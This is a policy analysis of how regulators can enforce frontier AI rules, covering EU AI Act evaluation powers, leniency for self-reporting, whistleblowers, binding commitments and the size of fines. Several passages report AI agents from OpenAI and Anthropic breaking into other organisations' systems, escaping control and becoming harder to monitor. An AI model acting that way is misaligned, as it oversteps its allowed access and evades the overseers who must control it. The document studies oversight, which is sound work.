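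Access can extend to source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can include all the access the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit it to that level. This goes further than the voluntary agreements of 2026, under which Anthropic, for instance, withheld its model architecture from METR. The main limit is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Checking whether a filter blocks biological requests, for example, would not justify demanding the weights.

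The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that can read the test questions could work out what the Commission suspects, or train the next version of the model to answer them well. But without these logs, the developer cannot check for itself whether an evaluator copied something secret. The regulation addresses this only indirectly, through security and confidentiality duties for the experts.

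Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission has to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It also looks at the expert's earlier appointments and contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months. The developer under evaluation can object in writing but cannot veto the choice. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

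The twelve-month test, applied strictly, would exclude much of the field, including METR and the other assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not require it to reject everyone who has one. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or draw up a standing list of experts, but for some years it will probably have to choose between experience and distance from the industry.

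Compelled access works better for checking claims about a model's behaviour than claims about what staff did, which still require records or witnesses. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises, but these come from the rules for certain AI systems, not from Articles 91 to 93. The Commission therefore has to work out the order of events inside a company mainly from documents that the company supplies.

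### Measures, proceedings and second looks

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its basic duties without evaluating the model first. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding.

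Proceedings are the formal route to a fine, but the Commission can investigate before opening them. Regulation 2026/1755 also allows interim measures before proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. These require an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination. In terms of the decision rule, the Commission can act on a lower p when H is very high and waiting could let the harm happen.

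Once the Commission sends preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The 21-day minimum does not apply to requests for information, whose deadlines the Commission sets case by case. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

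The confidentiality rules also make it harder for a company to hide evidence behind blanket claims. The Commission can require the company to justify each confidentiality claim and provide a non-confidential description of each redacted passage. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

The regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case on grounds that include measures that did not work, a broken binding commitment, a significant change in the model's systemic risk, and a closing decision based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose a developer reports five incidents, the Commission closes the case, and a newspaper then uncovers a sixth from the same month. The Commission could reopen the case because the list was incomplete, even if it could not prove that anyone had lied. This makes closing a case too early less harmful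 and gives the developer a reason to disclose the sixth incident while the case is still open.

### From informal talks to formal questions

The Commission had been taking these steps for months before it could compel anyone. In May 2026, a spokesperson said OpenAI had offered access to a model, while talks with Anthropic were good but had not reached that point, according to KFGO. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

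The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

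One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered what the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Mondaq, the other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

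Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission sent no request to some advanced developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Not sending cooperative companies a formal request saves everyone work, but it makes answers harder to compare.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin had not independently confirmed the report.

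On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, and which models were behaving unexpectedly, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. A spokesperson said the questions also covered how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

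Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission therefore had no way of knowing how many incidents were missing from the reports, and even an honest developer might not be able to tell it.

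The latest reported step is a plan, not confirmed by the Commission, to open formal proceedings against both companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people on 4 December who expected the proceedings to begin that month or in January. Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, so it may be describing an earlier request than the one of 6 November. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

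#### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Any proceedings will have to deal with the Act's research exemption, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission may also lack the power to compel access to an unreleased model under Article 92, because an evaluation must concern a model that meets that definition.

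The opposing argument is based on the company's duties. KultureGeek notes that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument seems stronger when one of the models involved was already on sale, because the exemption covers only the period before release. It is weaker for a model that was never released, which is the case outsiders know least about. A court may have to decide between the two arguments.

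### The open letter and the case for patience

In November, three research and advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the leaders of the EU's member states to ask for full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they urged the Commission to follow its information requests with every later step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' self-declarations, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

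The complaint is largely correct about the steps taken so far. When a developer receives a request for information, it writes the answers and selects the supporting documents. The threat of a fine for misleading answers does little to deter false answers that nobody can recognise. Computing power is a good place to start checking, because the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk based on how much was used to train it. A developer that understates this amount could escape the extra duties.

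One claim in the letter goes beyond what the Commission had established. The letter states that AI systems attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents, but the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected. The claim may still be true, but it is the kind that the letter calls on officials to verify.

The Commission has good reasons to take its time. Article 92 allows an evaluation of compliance only when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so officials have to read developers' replies before they can say what is missing. They had received the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic ten days before Bloomberg reported the plan for proceedings. If the Commission skips this review, a developer could challenge the evaluation in court, and an early defeat would weaken later cases.

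Capacity is another reason. The AI Office employed more than 140 people in June, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is well short of the hundreds that Stein and colleagues thought audits alone could need. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests of the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An evaluation that starts before these are ready might miss a dangerous capability and wrongly clear the developer.

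The Commission can also wait with little risk of losing its power to fine. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

The evidence will not last as long as the Commission's right to fine. Developers replace models within months, employees leave, and the outside investigators at OpenAI in August could no longer run the main model from the Hugging Face attack. If the Commission delays an evaluation, there may be nothing left to examine, even though it can still fine a breach later. It could therefore take its time over proceedings but immediately require both companies to preserve the models, logs and messages that its experts might need. For released models, it can also begin an evaluation on the ground of systemic risk, without having to find the companies' replies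 insufficient.

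## Rewarding disclosure and cooperation

Developers often know about their own breaches long before an inspector could find them. A regulator that persuades them to report a breach doesn't have to search for it, and may learn of it early enough to limit the harm. The regulator can offer a smaller fine or lighter supervision in return, but if the reward is too generous, a developer can break a commitment, report the breach and still profit.

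### How large the reduced fine can be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the economic model of deterrence. The regulator charges anyone who reports their own breach a fixed fine, set just below what they would expect to lose by staying silent. This gives offenders a reason to report and deters breaches almost as strongly as before.

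In the earlier example, the regulator inspects 13.3% of major releases, and inspections find half of the breaches in those releases. The chance of detection is therefore 6.7%, which makes the expected sanction $40 million out of a possible $600 million. If the reduced fine for self-reporting is $39 million, a developer that has skipped the biological test is better off reporting it. The reduced fine weakens deterrence only for developers that would gain between $39 million and $40 million from skipping the test.

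The regulator saves inspections because it no longer has to look for breaches it already knows about. Suppose the developer reports breaches in five of its 20 major releases. The regulator can draw its inspections from the other 15 and needs an average of 2.0 inspections instead of 2.7. It still has to inspect those 15 at the full rate, because the threat of detection makes reporting worthwhile.

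Reporting also replaces a small chance of a huge fine with the certainty of a smaller one, which Kaplow and Shavell count as an advantage. For dangerous models, early warning probably matters more than either advantage. If a breach causes $100 million of harm unless the regulator learns of it in time, inspections alone prevent an average of $6.7 million per breach, whereas a prompt report could prevent the full $100 million.

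The next table shows what happens when the inspection rate changes and everything else stays the same.

| Inspection rate | Overall chance of detection | Reduced fine must be below | Result for a developer that gains $40 million, then reports and pays that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 13.3% | $80 million | Loses about $40 million |
| 13.3% | 6.7% | $40 million | Roughly breaks even |
| 6.7% | 3.3% | $20 million | Keeps about $20 million |
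| 1.3% | 0.67% | $4 million | Keeps about $36 million |

A regulator that halves its inspections therefore has to halve the reduced fine to $20 million, or a developer that cares only about money will stay silent. But at $20 million, a developer can profit by skipping the test and then reporting that it did, so leniency can reduce the number of inspections needed but cannot replace them.

#### Breaches the developer has not found

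The calculation assumes the developer knows about its breach. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 10% chance that some team skipped a test by mistake, and that finding out would cost $1 million. If it doesn't investigate, its expected sanction is 0.1 × 0.067 × $600 million = $4 million. If it investigates and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $1 million plus a tenth of the reduced fine. Investigating is worthwhile only if the reduced fine is below $30 million.

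A fine that low would benefit a developer that skipped the test on purpose, gained $40 million and then claimed to have discovered the problem. The regulator can treat the two cases differently by always recovering the gain and reducing only the punishment on top of it. A team that lost track of a test may not have launched any earlier, so it would have little to repay. A developer that launched early would have to repay the whole $40 million, so it would report the skipped test only if the inspection rate were at least 13.3%.

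Developers also need to know the reward in advance. When national authorities set fines for AI systems, the EU AI Act directs them to consider whether the company reported its own breach. The Act's provision on fines for general-purpose models contains no such factor. The Commission may still be lenient, but a developer deciding whether to report a breach cannot work out what it would gain. A published discount on fines would let it do so.

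### Evidence from environmental self-policing

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of bargain since the mid-1990s. Under its Audit Policy, it reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation itself, promptly discloses it and corrects it. The company must find the violation independently of any government inspection, so it cannot wait for inspectors to arrive and then confess.

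Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared the violations in these cases with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and it was more likely to concern a reporting duty and less likely to concern emissions.

Companies may have disclosed the small violations and hidden the large ones, or internal audits may find paperwork errors most easily. Comparing detected violations cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of a scheme's success. For example, if an AI developer reports 50 late log entries, the regulator learns very little about whether it tested its most dangerous model.

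*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports a more encouraging result. It compares the records over time of facilities that had voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves with those of facilities that had not. The disclosers improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from them, and Toffel and Short conclude that this shift seemed justified.

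Fewer inspections can also make a company's record look cleaner, because inspectors find fewer of its violations. This problem affects the results on pollution less than those on compliance. In the 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to self-policing had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

The working paper also found strong evidence of both the improvement and the lighter scrutiny among facilities with clean records, but no such evidence among those with a history of problems. Disclosure was therefore a useful signal mainly when it came from companies the regulator already had some reason to trust.

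Companies chose whether to disclose, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of self-policing from the effect of the kind of management that volunteers for it. This matters less to a regulator deciding whom to inspect, who only needs to know which companies will behave well. The bigger problem in applying the result to AI is that frontier developers' records are still too limited for anyone to tell which of them belong in the group where disclosure was a sign of good behavior.

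Researchers have also reached different conclusions about whether inspections lead companies to use the Audit Policy, although the theory predicts that they do. If inspections have little effect in practice, perhaps because managers misjudge the chance of detection, a regulator will have to publicize its inspections as well as carry them out.

### Rewards for AI developers

Regulators and lawmakers have used or proposed at least four rewards for cooperation, and developers could get each one without becoming safer.

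| Reward | Abuse it invites | Condition that would limit the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter supervision for signing a code | Signing and changing little | The regulator checks adherence on a sample of releases |
| Smaller fines for developers with commitments | Making promises as insurance against a fine | Only commitments carried out before the breach count |
| Fewer inspections | Reporting trivial breaches to earn trust, then hiding a serious one | The inspection rate never falls below the deterrent rate |
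| Protection from liability for certified developers | Choosing a lenient certifier and spending less on safety | Protection covers only claims that an independent auditor verified |

#### Signing the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most developed example. A developer joins by sending a signed form. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork.

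The Commission expects developers that do not sign the code to report how they intend to comply with the Act, and its guidelines suggest analyzing the gaps between their own measures and the code. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a law firm's summary, warns that these developers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

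The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not listed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties another way.

During the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not fully implemented its commitments as acting in good faith and help it to comply. This was reasonable because the code was published only weeks before the duties began, and security measures take time to build. But it also meant that a developer could enjoy the benefits of signing for a year while putting off the expensive commitments.

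Signing the code does not give a developer a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. The Commission sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Lighter supervision is fairly safe if it only means less paperwork. If it meant half as many inspections, the expected sanction in the example would fall to $20 million, and a developer could profit by signing the code and then skipping the test.

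#### Counting commitments when setting fines

The Commission may also consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. In describing the guidelines, PYMNTS refers to commitments "made" in the code, while Paul, Weiss refers to commitments "implemented" in line with it. Making a commitment takes little effort, so the regulator should reward only those that the developer has carried out.

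Even a modest discount raises the inspection rate needed for deterrence. If every signatory could expect 20% off, the $600 million sanction would fall to $480 million, and the required rate would rise from 13.3% to 16.7%. The discount is worth offering only if carrying out the commitments prevents breaches or makes them easier to detect. For instance, a commitment to store test logs in a form that nobody can alter would make breaches easier to detect.

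#### Fewer inspections

A developer that reports its own breaches may deserve some relief from inspections, but the regulator has to consider which breaches the developer reports. Suppose half of all developers are hiding a serious breach, and 80% of those hiding one would report a late document to look open. If 80% of the honest developers would also report a late document, such a report leaves the probability of a hidden breach at 50%.

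A safer reward is to make each inspection easier. The regulator could ask a cooperative developer for one set of records instead of several overlapping ones, or review its planned releases faster. These benefits are worth money to the developer but don't change its chance of being inspected.

#### Protection from liability

Fathom's proposal for licensed verifiers would give certified developers partial protection in lawsuits. This would appeal to developers because a single accident could cost them more than any regulatory fine. But it would also reduce their incentive to prevent accidents.

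Suppose a safeguard costs $15 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A fully liable developer would install it, because it reduces the developer's expected liability by $20 million a year. If certification halves the developer's liability, the saving falls to $10 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The certificate then makes the public safer only if the verifier requires that safeguard, or others at least as good, and checks that it works.

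Lawmakers could tie the protection to particular claims. If an auditor confirmed that the developer ran the biological test before a release, that finding could help the developer defend against a claim that it failed to test the model, but it should have no bearing on a lawsuit over stolen weights. The developer should also lose the protection if it withheld evidence from the auditor.

### Whistleblowers as a check on selective disclosure

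A company that reports only its minor breaches relies on its employees to keep quiet about the rest. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes their silence harder to rely on.

Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of learning about a skipped biological test from an employee, independently of any inspection. The overall chance of detection rises from 6.7% to 1 − (0.933 × 0.9) = 16%, and the expected cost of hiding the breach rises from $40 million to $96 million. The regulator can then charge well over $40 million for a self-reported breach, and the company will still prefer to report it.

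Protected employees also put pressure on the company to report quickly. If the discount is available only until the regulator learns of the breach from someone else, a manager who delays risks losing it because someone on the team may report first. The regulator can strengthen this effect by withdrawing the discount on a minor breach if it later finds that the company knowingly left out a serious one.

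California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the statute to the authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. The protection against retaliation covers only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a missing test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

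The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Sources still face some risk in formal proceedings. Under the European Commission's rules on proceedings, people who voluntarily supply their own documents agree that the Commission may later grant access to those documents. The accused company can receive a version without the confidential parts, and its outside lawyers may see the full text. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

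An employee who writes a detailed statement could therefore reveal their identity through what they know. The AI Office could lower this risk by explaining these rules before anyone submits a document, and by using tips to request the same facts from the company. For example, if a whistleblower reports that nobody ran a test in May, officials can ask for the logs of every test that spring.

Protection does little when only a few people know about a breach, since the company can guess who spoke. The dismissals at OpenAI, whatever their cause, have probably made some researchers elsewhere more cautious. A law against retaliation helps an employee after the retaliation, often after a long lawsuit, so a regulator should not assume that passing one will automatically produce the 10% in the example.

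### Binding commitments

A developer under investigation can offer to change its practices, which is more useful than a confession. Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, if the offer concerns a model with systemic risk, the Commission can make it binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

This lets the developer avoid a longer investigation and help choose the measures, and the Commission gets them sooner than it could through a contested decision. But the developer has an incentive to offer the least demanding measures that will close the case, and the Commission may accept too little because it wants to free its staff for other work.

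A case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, shows how quickly such a bargain can work. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed whether the rewards were addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. It then offered to withdraw them permanently from the EU and promised not to launch another programme to get round the withdrawal. The Commission made both commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened the case, and said it would monitor compliance.

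The Commission closed the case without fining TikTok or deciding whether the company had broken the law. It obtained the withdrawal it wanted, but other platforms did not get a ruling on which similar rewards they could offer.

Monitoring was also unusually easy. Anyone in France or Spain could open the app and see whether the rewards were gone, although deciding whether a new programme gets round the withdrawal would take more judgement. A promise to run a biological test before every release leaves no such public trace. The Commission would have to write the means of checking into the commitment itself. For the hypothetical developer, the terms could read:

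- The developer deposits a fingerprint of each test log with an outside body on the day of the test.
- An auditor chosen by the Commission checks all 20 major releases each year, and a random sample of the minor ones.
- The developer reports any missed test within five days.
- The terms last for three years and apply to any model that replaces the current ones.

The Digital Services Act expressly allows a fine for breaking a commitment, but the AI Act is less clear. It allows a fine when a developer fails to comply with a measure the Commission "requested", and a developer could argue that the Commission did not request a commitment the developer offered voluntarily. The Commission can at least reopen the case. Its position would be stronger if its decision also stated which of the developer's existing duties each commitment serves, because breaking a commitment would then be evidence that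 the developer had breached that duty.

### The UK Information Commissioner's programme

Britain has tried a cooperative approach with a larger group of developers, though only for data protection. In 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) set up a supervision programme for companies that train foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. It chose eleven developers based on their likelihood of non-compliance, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data.

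In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten of them had "made, or committed to make" changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh, X.AI, was still under formal investigation, and the ICO had paused its supervision of the company. The ICO (2026) had opened that investigation on 3 February, along with one into the company behind the social network X, after reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent.

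That phrase covers changes at very different stages. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's account of the ICO's report, helps distinguish them.

| Change | Status | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer notices about personal data in model training | Developers have published or updated them | What the notice says, but not whether it describes the training data correctly |
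| Better written justifications for using personal data without consent | Promised | Nothing, unless the developer or the ICO publishes them |
| Evidence that safeguards for people's rights work | Promised | Nothing yet |
| Easier ways for people to exercise their rights | A mixture of changes made and promised | Whether a developer answers a request properly |

The ICO says it is monitoring progress against the commitments. Its announcement reports no independent test of the finished changes and does not list which changes each developer has completed. According to TLT, the ICO used information from the developers to help decide where to focus its supervision.

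National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* notes that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data. A company in that position can publish a clear and sincere notice that is wrong, so the notice is weak evidence for some of its claims. To check the notice, the ICO would need to search a random sample of the training data for names, addresses and medical details, then compare the results with what the notice says.

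The programme still did what outsiders could not have done. The ICO saw weaknesses in the companies' internal justifications, such as missing evidence that they needed the personal data at all, and got ten competitors to respond to the same criticisms. Published notices also give the ICO a fixed statement to test later. A developer's position is harder to test when it is spread across several vague documents.

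It is uncertain how much the threat of enforcement helped. The ICO promises to keep working with developers that "engage constructively" and to intervene where companies expose people to avoidable harm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. The investigation of X.AI makes that warning more believable. But the investigation began with reports of harmful images, and nothing in the ICO's announcement suggests that X.AI had refused to cooperate, so X.AI is not an example of a company that lost its reward by staying silent.

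All these duties come from existing data protection law, so a developer could meet every one of them and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The ICO has since asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent incidents with AI agents, which is somewhat closer to the subject of the safety commitments. It asked what risk assessments and safeguards were in place when the tests began. A regulator can check the answers against dated records instead of relying on a promise to improve.

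## Making the threat of sanction credible

When a regulator and a developer bargain over access or remedies, each compares the terms on offer with what it expects if the talks fail. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser made this point about divorce in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979). Most couples settle without a trial, but what each spouse will accept depends on what a court would probably award, the cost of a trial, and each side's willingness to gamble on one.

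Suppose the regulator asks the developer for an audit that would cost it $5 million in staff time and delay. If the developer refuses, the regulator will sue. The developer expects to spend $2 million on lawyers and thinks it has a 60% chance of losing. Under a law with a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of refusing is 0.6 × $1 million + $2 million = $2.6 million, so the developer refuses. If the penalty is $600 million, the expected cost of refusing is $362 million, and the developer would accept a far more intrusive audit.

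The credibility of a sanction depends just as much on what enforcing it would mean for the regulator. If a lawsuit would occupy two of the regulator's six lawyers for three years, the developer can guess that the regulator would rather accept a narrow audit than sue. Raising the maximum penalty does little to change that preference.

### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe a regulator's enforcement options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its loss. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when a company resists and moves back down when it cooperates. Most cases end near the base because the company knows the regulator can impose harsher sanctions.

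They also warned that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will rarely dare to use it. A one-year ban on all the hypothetical developer's models would cost it $20 billion in revenue. If the developer sees a 1% chance that the regulator would impose the ban after finding a breach, its expected loss is $200 million. A $600 million fine that the developer considers 50% likely carries an expected loss of $300 million, so the smaller sanction deters more.

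### When a developer should believe the threat

The deterrence condition assumes that every breach an inspector finds leads to the full sanction. To impose that sanction, the regulator needs the legal power to punish the breach, evidence that stands up in court, staff to bring the case, and political leaders who will let it proceed. Suppose these requirements are met independently, with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 80% and 50%. Then only about one in four detected breaches leads to a sanction, and the inspection rate needed to deter the developer rises from 13.3% to 53%.

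Legal power is uncertain in the United States because the federal government is contesting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A state attorney general who sues a developer may therefore have to defend the statute as well as prove the breach.

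The evidence a case requires depends on the wording of the offence. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would punish false statements in a developer's transparency report only if the developer made them "knowingly". Prosecutors could not prove that with a missing test log alone and would need messages or witnesses showing what managers knew.

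Illinois has partly addressed the capacity problem by charging large developers for the cost of administering its new law. But the fees go to the state's emergency management agency, while only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

The political will to impose sanctions is harder to write into a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the European Commission has questioned most closely, are American, so a large fine would affect relations with Washington. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Brussels hopes the November elections have weakened President Trump enough to make a global AI agreement more likely. Officials who want that agreement may hesitate to impose a fine, or may see one as a way to show they are serious.

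Finally, the sanction must be small enough that the regulator would use it. If hospitals and banks rely on a model, withdrawing it overnight could do more harm than the missing test. The regulator then needs something between a warning and a withdrawal, such as a limit on new customers or on the model's most dangerous functions.

### Sanctions in law at the end of 2026

The European Union has the largest fines. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer, 3% is $600 million, the sanction in the earlier examples. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but only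 for certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026). Both states make a large developer's own safety framework enforceable by penalizing the developer for breaking it, but only the attorney general can sue.

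Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies New York's penalty amounts. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Instrument | Position at the end of 2026 | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can fine model developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, or removal of the model from the EU market |
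| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits required from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A bill | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

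#### The Illinois audits

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework and transparency duties. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require that they be viewed in reading rooms and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

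The state receives the redacted copy as well. The attorney general may therefore learn that the auditor found a "material deviation" without seeing the passage that would prove it. Obtaining the redacted text would require an investigation or a lawsuit.

A developer could also ignore the act and pay the penalties. One that hires no auditor risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time, which is probably no more than an AAL-2 audit would cost. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but the specific penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. The attorney general might be able to seek a court order under other laws, but the act does not mention one.

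### Which fines could deter the developer

Inspections find only half of breaches, so even if the regulator inspects every release, a sanction below $80 million cannot by itself deter the hypothetical developer from skipping the biological test to gain $40 million.

| Sanction for one skipped test | Amount | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum | $600 million | 13.3% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $60 million | 133%, which is impossible |
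| California | $1 million | 8,000%, which is impossible |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 2,667%, which is impossible |
| All three states together, later violations | $7 million | 1,143%, which is impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, if the breach lasts a year | $365 million | 21.9% |

The EU fine deters breaches only if the Commission is willing to impose a large share of the maximum. The state penalties are too small to deter them at any inspection rate. If all fifty states adopted California's cap and sued over the same breach, the total would be only $50 million.

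A prosecutor could try to count several violations. A developer that skipped the test broke its framework, and if it then reported that the test took place, it also made a false statement and published a non-compliant document. Those are three violations, but under California's cap it would take 80 to deter the developer, even if every release were inspected. Counting each release separately doesn't help, because the developer's gain also grows with each release. A developer that skipped the test on all 20 major releases would owe California up to $20 million and would have gained $800 million.

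Penalizing each day of a violation is more effective. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced in July, treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. The maximum penalty passes $80 million after 80 days. But a developer could launch early, run the missing test three weeks later and owe no more than $21 million, so a short breach would still be profitable.

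State lawmakers had considered larger penalties. A California State Assembly analysis records that amendments to SB 53 lowered its maximum penalty from $10 million. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original amounts were below $80 million.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, came closer. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it capped penalties for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the caps would be $100 million and $300 million. The first amount deters at an inspection rate of 80% and the second at 26.7%.

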